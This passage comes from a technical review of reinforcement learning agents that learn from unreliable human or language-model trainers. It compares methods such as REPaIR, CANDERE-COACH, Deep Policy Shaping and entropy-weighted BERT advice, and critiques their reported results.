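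That standard is generous, because half of the fixed values are below 0.5 and so treat the trainer as wrong more often than right. Few designers would choose 0.1 for a trainer they expected to be mostly right. When the trainer labelled 80% of states correctly, REPaIR beat five values, probably the five below 0.5. If so, it beat none of the values from 0.6 upwards and lost to two of them. The sweep also leaves out 0.5, which is equivalent to Q-learning without a trainer. REPaIR outperformed Q-learning when at least 60% of states had correct labels, but Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report no such gain at 40% or below. So at 40%, where REPaIR beat all ten fixed values, ignoring the trainer might have worked just as well.

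Mislabelling whole states is also very different from the independent noise that Advise assumes. Suppose the best action in a state receives ten labels. With independent errors and C = 0.8, about eight are "right", and the net count of six clearly favours that action. In a mislabelled state all ten are "wrong", so an agent with Ĉ = 0.8 puts the odds against the best action at about a million to one, and more labels make this worse. A single estimate of C doesn't help much either, since an average of 0.8 would still be badly wrong in every state. One value of C describes the trainer everywhere only at the ends of the sweep, 0% and 100%. The sweep therefore shows how policy shaping copes with a trainer who is consistently wrong in some states, but gives little evidence about how much a wrong Ĉ harms learning when errors are independent.

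The thresholds also need tuning. In a test on a real robot arm, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set them to 0 and 0.95 with the same policy shaping algorithm. The arm had to find and grasp a cup on a 4×4 grid. An object detector acted as the trainer, and the gripper hid the cup completely in a quarter of the states. The area under the learning curve averaged 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with a fixed Ĉ of 0.8, and 1,027 with 0.2. With five runs per method, the differences weren't statistically significant (p = 0.44).

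Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, applied the best-total idea to trainers who tell the agent which action to take. They added a check on whether the trainer repeats the same advice in the same state, and set the agent's trust in the advice to the lower of the two scores. They tested this in a small grid world with one badly advised state. When the bad advice varied, the agent learned significantly faster than one whose trust simply declined over time, but when the trainer repeated the same mistake, there was no discernible advantage. The best total reveals bad advice only after the agent has found something better, which may take a while if it follows its trainer. Adding a third signal, simulated signs of hesitation in the trainer, restored the advantage, but the simulation made these signs correct 95%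 of the time.

### Filtering without a reward function

If the agent has no trustworthy reward, it can look for labels that don't fit the pattern of the others. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) trains a classifier to predict the trainer's label from the state and action. When the agent draws a batch of past labels, it keeps the ones the classifier predicts well and flips some of the ones the classifier predicts worst. The method relies on neural networks learning the regular part of noisy data before they memorise the mistakes.

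This method still requires C. The agent keeps a share of labels equal to one minus the noise rate, so it must know the noise rate, 1−C, in advance. The classifier usually also needs a few labels that are known to be correct. In Cart Pole, a task of balancing a rod on a moving cart, it needed at least 30 clean labels to succeed and 35 to do well when 30% of labels were wrong. The supposedly clean labels were still usable when 10% or 20% of them were wrong, but performance began to fall at 30%.

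The supply of labels also mattered in the experiments. In Cart Pole, an existing algorithm with no filter learned the task even with 40% of labels wrong, as long as labels kept coming, but its performance got worse over time when the number of labels was limited. The filter helped most when labels were limited, though it still fell short of success at 40% noise in the harder task of landing a spacecraft.

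### Capping the trainer's influence

Deep Policy Shaping, the neural-network version by Wei and colleagues, puts C inside the function that the network learns to minimise. If y is the network's probability that an action is good, a "right" label contributes

loss = −log(y × Ĉ + (1−y) × (1−Ĉ))

and a "wrong" label contributes the same with Ĉ and 1−Ĉ exchanged. With Ĉ = 0.8, a single label can cost at most 1.61 nats, however strongly the network disagrees with it. With Ĉ = 1, the cost has no upper limit, and one false label can dominate a training step.

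Ĉ affects the network differently from a table of label counts. For one "right" label, the loss is lowest at y = 1 for any Ĉ above 0.5, so a network that fits its data perfectly becomes certain after one label. If similar states produce many labels, 80% of them "right", the best-fitting y is 1 for any Ĉ between 0.5 and 0.8, but 0.83 for Ĉ = 0.95. With enough training, an overestimate therefore makes the network less certain. Early in training it has the opposite effect, because a higher Ĉ makes each label move the output further. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger in practice.

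The second safeguard is a shrinking cap on the network's influence. Wei and colleagues clamp the network's output to the range from 0.5−β to 0.5+β, where β starts at 0.5 and is multiplied at every step by a constant drawn at random between 0.99997 and 0.999997. The table shows the largest factor by which the labels can multiply one action's odds against another's under this clamp.

| Steps | Fastest fading | Slowest fading |
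|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (labels stop) | 6.7 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 6.7 |

The clamp works for any value of Ĉ, so it limits the harm from an overestimate or even from an inverted trainer. But it also reduces the influence of correct labels at the same rate as that of incorrect ones.

Wei and colleagues tested policy shaping with noisy labels on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. Averaged over 100 random settings, the area under the learning curve was 16% higher than without a trainer when all labels were correct, 4% higher at C = 0.75, and 2% lower at C = 0.6. Only the 16% gain was statistically significant. At C = 0.6, a rival method with no accuracy parameter did 6% worse than having no trainer, a statistically significant difference. Ĉ equalled the true C in every test, so these results don't show how the agent performs when its estimate of the trainer's accuracy is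 wrong.

### Weighting the trainer by agreement

Other researchers skip the probability model and ask how often the trainer's recommendations coincide with the agent's own choices. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, has the agent keep its N best policies learned from reward, plus a separate policy learned from the trainer's labels. The weight of the trainer is

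w = (sum of performance × agreement over the N policies) / (sum of performance)

Suppose three Tetris policies clear 100, 80 and 20 lines per game, and they agree with the trainer's policy on 70%, 60% and 20% of moves. The weight is the average agreement, weighted by lines cleared, which is (70 + 48 + 4)/200 = 0.61. The agent multiplies the trainer's feedback by this weight and adds the result to the value learned from reward.

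Four people without expert knowledge gave feedback about twice per game of Tetris. The agent cleared significantly more lines than one without a trainer, and more than one that reduced the weight of the trainer's feedback on a schedule. In a simulated soccer task, the participants deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, and the agent still did better than one learning without a trainer. Sridharan didn't vary the error rate systematically, so the results don't show how the weight changes with a poor trainer.

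An agreement rate isn't an estimate of C, even though the estimators described earlier start from the same comparison. In a state with two actions, a trainer who guesses agrees with any policy half the time and gets a weight of 0.5, whereas Advise would give those labels no weight. An inverted trainer who always disagrees with a good policy gets a weight of zero, so the agent ignores useful labels instead of reversing them. The weight also enters a sum with rewards, which again raises the question of how many points a label is worth.

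Lin, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Explore, Exploit or Listen*, avoid that question by having the agent follow either the trainer or its own network at each step. The trainer, a program in their experiments, labels every available action good or bad, and the agent picks one of the good ones. Two checks determine how often the agent follows the trainer. The first depends on how well the network predicts the agent's returns. When the prediction error is at its highest so far, the agent always passes this check and can follow the trainer. When the error has fallen to 1% of that level, the agent passes about 30% of the time.

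The second check tracks agreement. The probability of listening rises by 0.4% after each agreement and falls by 0.2% after each disagreement, with a pull of 0.1% towards 0.5. Above 0.5, the probability keeps rising only if trainer and agent agree more than about half the time, but below 0.5 it rises if they agree more than about 17% of the time. Even a trainer who agrees on only 30% of moves would therefore keep a probability of about 0.5.

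In a maze in a Minecraft clone, accurate advice sped up learning, and an agent whose advice was right only 50% of the time did about as well as one with no trainer. This seems to be due to the first check. Lin and colleagues call the benefit of the agreement check "unclear". That check slightly slowed learning with a perfect trainer and seemed to cancel the gains as the trainer got worse. They didn't test trainers below 50%.

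### When the trainer is a language model

A language model can advise the agent at every step, and it produces a probability for each action along with the advice. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, use those probabilities in place of C. They trained BERT, an early and small language model, to imitate a program that knew the best move in a grid world where the agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. During learning they run BERT several times on the same description of the state, switching off a random tenth of its units each time, and average the answers. The entropy H of that average, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the actions, determines the mixture:

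final policy = (1−H) × language model's policy + H × agent's policy

Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) refined this design in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They used a route-planning algorithm as BERT's teacher and rescaled H to run from 0 to 1. In both studies, "uncalibrated" means a single run of BERT without the averaging.

| Method | Area under reward curve (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison) | Games won, 4×4 grid (Bhatta and colleagues) | Games won, 8×8 grid (Bhatta and colleagues) |
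|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy weighting | 4,319 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Uncalibrated model | 4,240 | 94.0% | 72.3% |
| Weight falling steadily to zero | 2,978 | 74.9% | 0.1% |
| No language model | 938 | 5.9% | 0.0% |

In the 2024 study, having an adviser made far more difference than calibrating it, and averaging added only 2%. The gap is much wider in the 2026 study, but both studies used a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much of it would recur. It is puzzling that the agent with the steadily falling weight won only one game in 1,000 on the larger grid, since the language model starts in full control and the same model with entropy weighting lost only three. The runs may have differed in more than the weighting.

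The 2026 test also provides little evidence about recovering from bad advice. The agent updated its policy every 50 games and lost only one game in 1,000 on the small grid, so it must have won at least 49 of the first 50, before it had learned anything. BERT, which matched the planner's move in 99.17% of states, was already solving the task.

The greater problem is using entropy, which measures how sure a model is, in place of C, which measures how often it is right. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison found that H exceeded 0.5 in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong, so the wrong advice got at least half the weight in the other 20%. Because the formula adds the two policies instead of multiplying them, the agent's experience can't override advice that is confident but wrong. Suppose BERT gives a wrong action a probability of 96% and each of the other four actions 1%. H is then about 0.14, and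 an agent that is certain of the right action still takes it only 15% of the time. Under the product rule, an agent whose experience favored the right action over the wrong one by 1,000 to 1 would be about ten times as likely to take the right one.

The estimate can also be too low. Bhatta and colleagues report an average gap of 0.20 between the model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time can't be overconfident by that much, so if both figures describe similar states, BERT was mostly underconfident, which in Advise corresponds to setting Ĉ too low. Both teams had measured the model's accuracy and could have tried it as a fixed Ĉ, but neither reports that comparison.

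Rescaling stated confidences can erase the difference between high and low ones. In *LLaPipe* (2025), a language model suggests steps for preparing data and attaches a confidence to each. The system rescales these numbers to add up to 1 and mixes the result with the agent's policy at a weight that can be fixed. Two suggestions at 0.9 then have the same effect as two at 0.3. *MIRA* (2026) avoids this by discarding low-confidence suggestions, and it limits how strongly the rest can discourage an action. Outside policy shaping, *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026) scales each training update by the confidence of the language models that judge questions and answers, with a minimum weight of 0.1. None of these rules reverses advice from a model that is confidently and consistently wrong.

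Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, use no measure of confidence. A language model writes a small program that recommends actions, and the agent follows it in half of its exploratory moves. The program's influence therefore declines as the agent explores less. To test bad advice, Kadkol and Wong replaced one or two of the program's skills, such as finding the key, with random moves, and the agent still learned faster than without help. Random moves are a mild test because they resemble a trainer with C near chance. A program that steadily led the agent away from the key would be a harder test.

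### What each method needs

| Method | What the designer must supply | What happens when labels are scarce | Can it reverse labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPaIR | Correct reward function, two thresholds, fixed Ĉ | Judges each label alone, but needs repeated visits to judge it fairly | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Noise rate, usually some clean labels | Clean labels become a large part of the total | Yes |
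| Deep Policy Shaping | Ĉ and a fading rate | Extends labels to similar states, with a risk of fitting false ones | Only if Ĉ is below 0.5 |
| Sridharan | Reward that ranks policies correctly | Bases the weight on a poorly trained feedback policy | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward function, settings for both checks | Relies on its own network | No |
| Entropy weighting | Language model trained on the task | Gets advice at every step | No |
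| Kadkol and Wong | Advice program, exploration schedule | Gets advice whenever it wants it | No |

The language-model methods avoid the scarcity of human feedback by replacing the human trainer, which works only if someone can build a competent adviser. The BERT systems required a program that could already produce the best moves.

A person who gives only a few dozen labels is the hardest case. The agent may never return to most of the labelled states, so REPaIR has little to compare, and a clean set of 30 labels could use up all the labels available. A moderate fixed Ĉ with a clamp requires the least data. In the per-action form, keeping every weight between 0.05 and 0.95 would limit the labels' effect on the odds between any two actions to a factor of 19. Without a clamp, four false labels at Ĉ = 0.95 can shift those odds by a factor of about 130,000. The clamp would also limit the benefit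 of correct labels, and nobody seems to have measured that loss when Ĉ is wrong.
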